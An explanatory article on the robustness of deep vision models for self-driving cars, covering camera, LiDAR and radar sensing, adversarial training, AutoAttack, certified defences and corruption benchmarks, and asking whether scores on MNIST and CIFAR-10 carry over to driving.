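# Robustness of deep vision models on the road: LiDAR, multiple sensors and time, compared with benchmark tests

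## What does a self-driving car perceive, and what does "robust" mean?

A deep vision model is a neural network that turns sensor data, most often images, into a description of what is there. Its robustness is how well it keeps working when the input differs from its test conditions, whether the difference arises naturally or someone creates it deliberately. Researchers have measured robustness mainly on small still pictures. A typical one, from the CIFAR-10 collection, shows a frog in 32 by 32 pixels, and the network only has to choose one of ten labels for it.

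When a self-driving car approaches a stopped lorry in rain at 100 km/h, its system has to find the lorry, estimate its position in metres, work out whether it is moving and brake in time. It relies on several sensors, which rain affects in different ways. This is a different task from recognising a lorry that someone has already cropped and centred in the image. At 12 camera frames a second, the car travels 2.3 m between frames. An error in one frame may do no harm, but if the errors last two seconds, the car travels 56 m in that time.

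### Camera, LiDAR and radar

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset that much later work uses. Two cars, each with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR, recorded its thousand 20-second scenes in Boston and Singapore. This equipment gives a fair idea of how much input a self-driving car receives.

A camera records the light that reaches it. Each nuScenes image has 1,600 by 900 pixels, about 1,400 times as many as the frog image. The camera captures edges, colour and texture, which make it the best of the three sensors for telling a lorry from a bridge. But an ordinary image doesn't record distances, so a model has to infer them from geometry and the usual sizes of objects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) of how these sensors fail, describes how low sun, condensation, raindrops on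 the lens and fog all degrade the image before any network receives it.

LiDAR measures distance directly. It fires a laser pulse, waits for the echo and computes

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the time between pulse and echo, and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from 200 m returns after about 1.33 microseconds. An error of 6.7 nanoseconds moves a point by 1 m, and the 2 cm accuracy of the nuScenes LiDAR corresponds to about 0.13 nanoseconds. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions and so builds up a point cloud, the set of 3D points that it returns for a scene. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, call this the most common LiDAR design and put its reach at more than 200 m, though the nuScenes unit manages only 70.

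Point clouds are precise but sparse, especially at a distance. Annotated objects in nuScenes contain up to 12,000 LiDAR points at 3 m and no more than about 100 at 80 m. *AD$^2$* (2026) identifies two further weaknesses, gaps between the scanning layers and poor detection of dark or mirror-like surfaces. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, and dirt on the sensor's window blocks them. Because LiDAR relies on timing, light that arrives at the wrong moment can put a point in the wrong place, whether it comes from a snowflake, another car's LiDAR or an attacker. The last case is called spoofing, which means sending a false signal into a sensor so that it reports something untrue.

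Radar does much the same with radio waves, and it also uses the Doppler shift of the echo to measure how fast an object approaches or recedes. Caesar and colleagues give it a range of 200 to 300 m. Its returns are even sparser than LiDAR's (at most about 10 on an object 50 m away in nuScenes) and less exact in position. Metal strengthens the echo, while wood is nearly transparent to radar. Newer "4D" radars add height to range, direction and velocity. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) rates them above cameras and LiDAR in rain, fog and snow because their waves pass through small airborne particles. Possenti and colleagues list multipath reflections, in which an echo bounces off a second surface and produces a ghost object, and water and dirt on the radar's cover, which weaken the signal. *AD$^2$* therefore overstates radar's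 robustness when it describes radar as independent of weather.

The stopped lorry is difficult for all three sensors. Rain blurs the camera image. Braking from 100 km/h at 5 m/s², a rough value for a wet road, takes 77 m, which is already more than the reach of the nuScenes LiDAR. Radar reaches far enough, but relative to the car, the lorry moves at the same speed as the road signs and bridges ahead, so its velocity does not distinguish it from them.

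### From sensor data to the brakes

In the classical design, separate modules handle the lorry in sequence, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual order. First, a detector takes images, a point cloud or both, and outputs a 3D box with a class ("truck"), position, size, heading and confidence score. Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a position and a velocity, here about zero. Prediction forecasts where the object will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, perhaps braking or changing lane, and control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

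Not every module is a neural network. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) ran two systems on a real car. One of them finds objects by deleting the ground from the LiDAR point cloud, clustering the remaining points and drawing a box around each cluster. Corrupted input may affect such a system differently from a deep detector.

Engineers can inspect and replace each part of the chain, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with how the parts connect. A perception module may improve on detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, and the planner works from a summary that leaves out some of the sensor data. To address these problems, developers of end-to-end driving models train the whole mapping from sensors to driving for the final task.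 The other system in the study by Lambertenghi and colleagues is a small example, a network of five convolutional and three fully connected layers that takes a camera image and outputs a steering command. It learned from 292,000 pairs of images and human commands, and it does not output boxes around objects such as lorries.

Many current systems keep more structure than that. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) distinguishes monolithic models, which turn sensor data directly into a plan or control command, from modular end-to-end models, which keep detection, tracking, prediction and planning as separate modules but train them jointly. Robustness testers can score the boxes and tracks from each stage of a modular system, jointly trained or not, but they can score a monolithic model only on its driving.

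### How researchers score a detector

A detection counts as correct if it matches a real object closely enough. The traditional measure is intersection over union, the area or volume that the detected and real boxes share divided by the total they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical ones, and the same position error lowers it more for small objects. If a box is 0.6 m off along the length of a 10 m lorry, the overlap is 9.4/10.6, or about 0.89. If it is 0.6 m off sideways for a pedestrian 0.6 m wide, the overlap is zero. Caesar and colleagues therefore match by the distance between centres on the ground, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Both detections fail at 0.5 m and pass at the other three thresholds.

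Precision is the share of a detector's outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A detector that outputs more doubtful boxes usually gains recall and loses precision. Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one number, the normalised area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages again, in nuScenes over the set of classes *C* and the set of distance thresholds *D*:

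$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C||D|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in D} \text{AP}_{c,d}$$

The nuScenes mAP is the average of 40 values, one for each combination of ten classes and four distance thresholds. It is therefore a different quantity from the mAP of a benchmark that matches by overlap, even for the same detector. The score also does not measure danger, since missing a lorry in the car's own lane counts the same as missing one parked across the junction.

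### Robust to what?

Papers use "robust" for three properties. The first is robustness to an attacker. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, usually within a perturbation budget, a limit on the size of the change. Any claim about attacks needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. On the road, an attacker may want the model to miss a real lorry (a hiding attack) or detect one that doesn't exist (an appearing attack). Papers on LiDAR use the terms "removal" and "injection".

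In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals and can, for instance, compute which change to each pixel raises the model's error fastest. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and may instead craft the input on another model, hoping it will also fool the target. Sato and colleagues, however, apply these terms to the sensor instead of the network. They call an attack on a LiDAR white-box if it requires advance knowledge of the scanning pattern.

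The second property, robustness to corruption, concerns degradation that no attacker causes, such as fog, blur, noise or a dead sensor. Safety engineers divide these problems into two kinds. Possenti and colleagues place a failing laser diode under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and fog under ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as built but is still inadequate. Robustness tests commonly mix the two kinds.

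The third is robustness to natural distribution shift, a difference that no one created deliberately between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained in Boston has to handle left-hand traffic and different makes of lorry in Singapore, even though its sensor works properly and no one is interfering. How much shift a driving system has to withstand depends on its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work.

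A model can have one of these properties without another, and the clearest demonstrations come from image classification.

A network can be robust to attacks without being robust to corruption. Adversarial training, which feeds a network adversarial examples as it learns, is the standard defence against attacks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it also helps against noise and blur, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that it badly hurts accuracy in severe fog and at severely altered contrast. In the contrast case, accuracy falls from 85.66% to 55.29%. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain this drop by arguing that adversarial training makes a network rely on coarse patterns and ignore fine detail, and that fog and contrast changes disturb the coarse patterns. This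 explanation cannot be complete, because when they trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog dropped from 74% to 46%.

*Corruption without natural shift.* Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, put 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, through 213 test conditions. They first had to separate robustness from plain accuracy, since a better model tends to do better on every test. Their measure of effective robustness is

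$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β the accuracy on the shifted test that ordinary models with the same acc₁ reach. A model with ρ = 0 is no more robust than its accuracy would suggest. Several models scored high on corruptions and had little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs gathered to match the original test. Across the models without standard training, the correlation between the two was 0.24. For robustness to attacks it was −0.05, in effect nothing.

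*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared versions of the same large network, ConvNext-L. One test measured robustness to natural shift, without an attack, using ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that an older network had misclassified. The version given ordinary training on a larger photo collection classified 59.8% of them correctly, compared with 14.1% for the adversarially trained version. However, ordinary training gives little protection against white-box attacks, which is why adversarial training exists.

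These tendencies have exceptions. In the same comparison, adversarial training raised accuracy on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 53.5% to 59.4%, relative to ordinary training on the same data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds the familiar trade-off, but also regimes in which adversarial perturbations improve robustness to distribution shift. Still, calling a perception model "robust" means little without naming the disturbance.

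### Open and closed loop

A claim of robustness also has to specify what the researchers measured. Model-level tests examine one network's outputs, while system-level tests examine the behaviour of the whole vehicle. In open-loop evaluation, the system runs on recorded data, and its outputs don't affect what it receives next. If it outputs a swerve, the next frame still comes from the path the human driver took. In closed-loop evaluation, in a simulator or on a real road, the outputs move the car and affect what the sensors pick up next.

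Suppose a model's steering leaves the car pointing 1 degree away from the direction of its lane. On a recording the error stays small, because every frame shows a well-centred car. On the road, if left uncorrected, it carries the car 1.2 m sideways within 70 m, into views that are rare in human driving data and where the model's next output may be worse. Guan and colleagues give this as the first structural reason why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree, since open-loop tests use situations that the expert reached, while closed-loop tests use situations that the model brought about itself. A model that notices the drift can also steer back, which an open-loop score doesn't measure. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the same disturbances on recordings and on a moving car, and found that some that looked mild on the recordings still led to lane departures or collisions.

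## What do robustness scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 measure?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each dataset includes 10,000 test images. Ordinary networks correctly label about 99% of the MNIST test images and 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so accuracy without an attacker has little room to improve. But if an attacker may change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels out of 255, an ordinary network's accuracy drops to zero.

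### Adversarial training and the attack inside it

Adversarial training got its usual mathematical form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[M(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad M(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the output of a network with weights θ moves away from the correct label *y* for image *x*. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, one number for each colour value, chosen from the perturbation budget 𝒮. The maximum, *M*, is the loss under the worst permitted attack. 𝔼 averages *M* over images and labels drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and training looks for the weights θ that minimise this average.

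For most scores in this field, 𝒮 contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, where ε is a fixed limit. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ budget. The usual values of ε are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

Nobody can compute *M* exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

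$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

With a budget of 8 levels, the attack can change a red value of 120 in a CIFAR-10 image to anything between 112 and 128. It starts from a random point in that range, say 117, and moves in steps of α = 2. At each step it computes the gradient ∇ₓ*L*, which indicates for each colour value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by a full step. If the sign for the red value stays positive, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, outside the budget, so the projection Π puts it back to 128. All 3,072 colour values in the image move in this way at once. After the last step, the tester checks whether the network still gives the correct label. Robust accuracy, the usual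 score, is the share of test images for which it does.

Training updates the network's weights on the attacked image instead of the original. With a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A single large step would take less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks overfitted to them and had no robustness to PGD.

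Their first results were 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. They took this as a sign that secure networks were within reach. The MNIST figure is less impressive than it looks because most pixels in a digit are close to pure black or white. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and lower a white one to 0.7 at the lowest, so a network could cancel most of the attack by rounding every pixel to black or white. This shortcut doesn't work for colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10. The MNIST network's accuracy also dropped sharply when the budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

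### Hidden gradients and a standard attack

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to PGD, so PGD fails even though adversarial examples still exist and another method could find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, though without proofs, and seven relied on masked gradients.

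Some of the seven defences cleaned up the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues ran this operation normally in the forward direction but treated it as "no change" when computing the gradient, since the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original. Other defences altered the image or the network at random, which made any single gradient misleading. Averaging the gradient over many random draws solved this. In a few defences, the input passed through so many successive network evaluations that the gradient vanished or exploded. For these, the attackers rewrote the input in terms of another variable to avoid differentiating through the whole chain.

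These attacks completely broke six of the seven defences, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9% for the defences on their own, and partly broke the seventh. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the nine defences, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Another is that an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails, even though he could replace the whole image. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masked defences show none of the five signs. Passing the checklist therefore doesn't prove that a defence is sound, although researchers had begun to treat it as proof.

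Testing every defence with the same attack is a more practical remedy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built such an attack, AutoAttack, after identifying two reasons why plain PGD overestimates robustness. One is the fixed step size, which the tester may choose badly. Their version of PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.

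The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient almost vanishes when a network is nearly certain of its answer. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient so small that it rounds to zero, which stops the attack. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that divides the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels any such multiplier.

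AutoAttack runs PGD with each of the two losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and a black-box attack that uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. The variety matters because one attack can miss failures that others find. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under the improved PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under the four attacks together.

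Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from the reported 64.25% to zero. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, to which attacks designed against a particular defence can be added.

### The current record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted models with AutoAttack and also records any stronger attack that someone has found. As of April 2026, the top model in its CIFAR-10 table for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is by Bartoldson and colleagues. It correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second because an attack adapted to that operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The network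 from Mądry's group scores 44.04% under attack, not far below its original score.

Progress has slowed. The best score was already 65.87% in late 2020, and the table contains no method newer than 2024. Training for robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 entries with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design, and found the robust ones 7.6 points less accurate on average.

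A robustness score means little unless the perturbation budget is stated. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network with PGD training has 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

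### Is 100% possible?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the remaining gap. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, it reduces to

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the data (α here is an exponent, not a step size). The first two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, but *E* remains. Converted into accuracy, it puts the ceiling near 90%. By their estimate, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best model used a little over 10²¹, so this extrapolates by a factor of almost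 a billion, and the exact figures deserve little trust.

The study also tested people, and their results give a reason to expect a ceiling. Three people labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which the study's best model failed under AutoAttack, and on average they got about 64% right. Assuming that they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the model labelled correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

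The team judged 727 of the images invalid because, after the attack, they no longer recognisably showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers saw a different object, and the network gave the same answer as they did. The benchmark still counts that answer as wrong. Removing the invalid images raises the best model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Three labellers, all from the research team, are too few to establish a human limit of 90%. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is supposed to guarantee that an attack doesn't change what a picture shows, but the images themselves are strong evidence that this guarantee fails when the attack targets a robust network on 32-by-32 images.

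### Robustness with a proof

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Certified defences rule this out by proving that no perturbation within a given limit can change the label. Randomized smoothing was the first method to make this feasible for full-size photographs, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for it.

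The method works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most frequent label. If the classifier gives that label with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the output. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and length here means ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

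In the proof, an attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps the old cloud, on which the classifier's behaviour is known. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and at right angles to the shift, and the probability of the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ). This probability reaches one half, where the majority can flip, exactly when the shift has length *R*.

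With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and *R* is about 0.58. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 2.7 levels out of 255. Moving every value by the full 8 levels that RobustBench allows gives a length of 1.74, so this certificate covers only some of the changes AutoAttack can make.

A larger σ gives a larger radius but obscures more of the image with noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, using a classifier with 44% ordinary accuracy. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound from many noisy runs on each image. This takes extra computation, and the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the user chooses, not with certainty.

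### Corruption without an attacker

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C test robustness to corruption. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built both in 2019 by running software filters over the existing CIFAR-10 test images and ImageNet validation images. There are 15 filters:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

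Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, so every original image yields 75 corrupted ones, and the CIFAR-10 version contains 750,000 images. The model is not supposed to be exposed to these corruptions before the test. For CIFAR-10-C, the usual score is average accuracy. For ImageNet-C, researchers divide a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and average the 15 ratios, so that hard corruptions do not dominate the score.

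The filters only imitate weather. Fog, for example, is a cloudy texture blended over the whole picture. It doesn't thicken with distance because the photographs contain no depth information. Driving benchmarks later extended this method to camera and LiDAR recordings.

Models score far higher on CIFAR-10-C than under adversarial attack. In an August 2025 copy of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10-C, an undefended network scores 73.46% and the best entries score 92.78%. The same undefended network has zero robust accuracy against AutoAttack. The highest-scoring network with ℓ∞ adversarial training reaches 82.82%, well behind methods that train on randomly distorted and blended images. One entry scored 85.04% after training on Gaussian noise, but part of that score comes from the fact that Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions.

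### What a score entitles one to say

A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that on 10,000 small images, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8 levels, the attacks tried so far left 7,371 correctly labelled. This is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it. For one model on the CIFAR-10 table, AutoAttack gave 71.28%, and adding attack images crafted on a related network lowered this to 64.20%. A certified accuracy is a lower limit, but only for the size of change it was calculated for and the way that size was measured. A CIFAR-10-C score is an average over 15 filters and may hide very low accuracy on one of them, as with the adversarially trained networks that did badly in fog and at altered contrast. None of these scores covers a sticker on a road sign, and separate evidence is needed to show how well they predict accuracy on new photographs, let alone on a road.

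Small benchmarks are still useful because they make it practical to test many defences. An attack needs hundreds or thousands of network runs per image, and an ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 one. On CIFAR-10, a university group can test dozens of other people's defences on the same images with the same attack budget, as Croce and Hein did. RobustBench also distributes many of the models it ranks, so anyone can try a new attack on them. Through such tests, researchers found that many published defences did not work. A defence that fails on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images is unlikely to protect a car, and finding the failure there takes much less computation.

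## Why might those scores not carry over to driving?

Carmakers would not install a CIFAR-10 network in a car, so anyone who applies a CIFAR-10 score to driving is arguing that the training method that made a small classifier robust will also make a driving system robust. That inference needs five premises.

- **Task:** a method that protects the choice of a label also protects finding and locating objects.
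- **Input:** the method still works when the input contains thousands of times as many values.
- **Allowed changes:** what happens on the road stays within the perturbation budget, or robustness within the budget extends beyond it.
- **Data:** a model that does well on the test images also does well on images from elsewhere.
- **Cost of error:** a higher average score means fewer dangerous errors.

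An inference with a false premise fails, but its conclusion may still be true. A method could work on the road for reasons that CIFAR-10 doesn't measure. To show that robustness does not transfer, researchers have to test the same method or models in the new setting and find that they fail.

### A different task and a larger input

Every CIFAR-10 picture contains an object, and the network only has to classify it. A detector also has to work out how many objects there are and where they are. CIFAR-10 therefore has no equivalent of attacks that hide an object, make a false one appear, or move a detected lorry 2 m to the side.

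Camera-based driving models can receive far larger inputs than models tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Six colour cameras with 1,600 by 900 pixels each, as on the nuScenes cars, produce 25,920,000 values at a time, over 8,000 times as many as one CIFAR-10 image. Detectors often shrink the images first. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) lists camera-based 3D detectors that run at 256 by 704 or 480 by 800 pixels, which is still 3.2 or 6.9 million values for six cameras.

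Input size affects what a perturbation budget means. If an attacker may change each of *n* values by up to ε, the largest change has an ℓ2 length of ε√*n*. With ε = 8/255, that is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 160 for the six camera images. The certified radius of 0.58 from the earlier randomized-smoothing example allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 2.7 levels out of 255. Spread across the six camera images, it allows only 0.03 of a level per value, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store.

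Large images aren't necessarily easier to attack. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so a network for large images may tolerate more noise. But researchers can't simply copy a budget or a certificate from one image size to another. For example, RobustBench's main ImageNet table uses a limit of 4 levels instead of 8, yet Bunzel still reports robust accuracies of only 26% to 64% for its models. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of image size.

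### Changes outside the budget

Suppose a sticker covers 10 by 10 pixels in one camera image and changes all three colour values of each pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ℓ2 length is

$$\sqrt{10 \times 10 \times 3 \times 0.5^2} = \sqrt{75} \approx 8.7$$

which is 15 times the certified radius of 0.58. A single pixel changed this much has a length of 0.87 and already exceeds the radius. Each altered value moves by about 128 levels, 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, yet the sticker covers only 0.007% of the image. A change of the same length spread evenly over all six cameras would move each value by 0.4 of a level, which nobody could see. The sticker may or may not fool the network, but the certificate offers no protection against it.

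A real attacker may not stay within a small perturbation budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that no human could detect, and found no compelling case. They did find attackers with looser constraints. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop or re-film it to evade copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design whole images from scratch.

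Gilmer and colleagues' main driving example is an attacker who wants cars to ignore a stop sign. He can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign, all without knowing any machine learning. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so engineers have to design cars that cope with missing ones. They support this with argument rather than experiments. A flattened sign attracts repair crews, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may work for longer, but they argue that the attacker can switch to a cruder method if the subtle one fails.

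*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) describes a threat model as a rule *N* that gives, for each input *x*, the set *N*(*x*) of inputs that the attacker may substitute for it. The worst-case loss is the maximum over *N*(*x*) instead of over small perturbations. If the real attacker has every option that the defender planned for and some more, this maximum can't be lower, so the measured robustness is an upper limit on the real robustness. But an attacker who can place a sticker and can't touch the rest of the image gains some options and lacks others. The small-budget score then sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on robustness to the sticker, and only an experiment can show how the two are related.

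In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with eight attacks, including attacks they had not been trained against. Four of the attacks were new. One changes the frequency values stored in a JPEG file, one overlays patterned noise, and two add fog or snow that the attacker optimises to cause errors. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than randomly generated ones but caused more errors.

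Since some attacks are harder to resist than others, Kang and colleagues scored a model *M* against an attack *A* relative to what training can achieve:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack at size ε*ₖ*, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack reaches. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as models trained against the attack. The last column below averages the score over six attacks that none of these models were trained on.

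| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against ℓ∞ attack | Mean score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 16 levels improves the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers the average against unforeseen attacks by almost 5. A leaderboard based on ℓ∞ attacks would therefore rank the 16-level model higher, even though it does worse on average against unforeseen attacks. Some of the robustness still carried over, since even the model trained at 32 levels scores more than twice as high against unforeseen attacks as the ordinary model. Training with an ℓ2 budget did better, with an average of 50.7, and substantially improved robustness against every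 attack except fog.

### New photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the premise about data under very favourable conditions, with no attacker and no change of task. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they used 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and for ImageNet 10,000 images uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period to the originals.

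Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. An obvious suspicion is that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images. If so, the newest models should have lost most, but they tended to lose least, and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was close to a straight line, in percentage points:

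$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7$$

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new test images were slightly harder than the originals. If even good models lose several points on a careful copy of a test set, an absolute score from one dataset poorly predicts performance on a street in another country, though the ranking of models is more dependable.

That regularity is the best argument for small benchmarks, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found it in many other settings. They trained over 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, after rescaling both with the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹. An *R*² of 1 means one accuracy predicts the other perfectly. *R*² was 0.997 between CIFAR-10 and another new test set, 0.990 for the artificial fog of CIFAR-10-C and 0.984 for satellite images from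 later years.

The pattern has exceptions. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, *R*² was 0.881 among models pretrained on ImageNet but 0.536 among models trained from scratch. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar tissue samples scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. None of Miller's datasets consists of road scenes.

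Miller's lines also relate ordinary accuracy on one test set to ordinary accuracy on another, so they aren't evidence that robustness scores carry over. They may even be evidence against it, because robust training lowers ordinary accuracy, by 7.6 points on average in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison. If the robust networks follow Recht's line, the loss would be about 13 points on new photographs.

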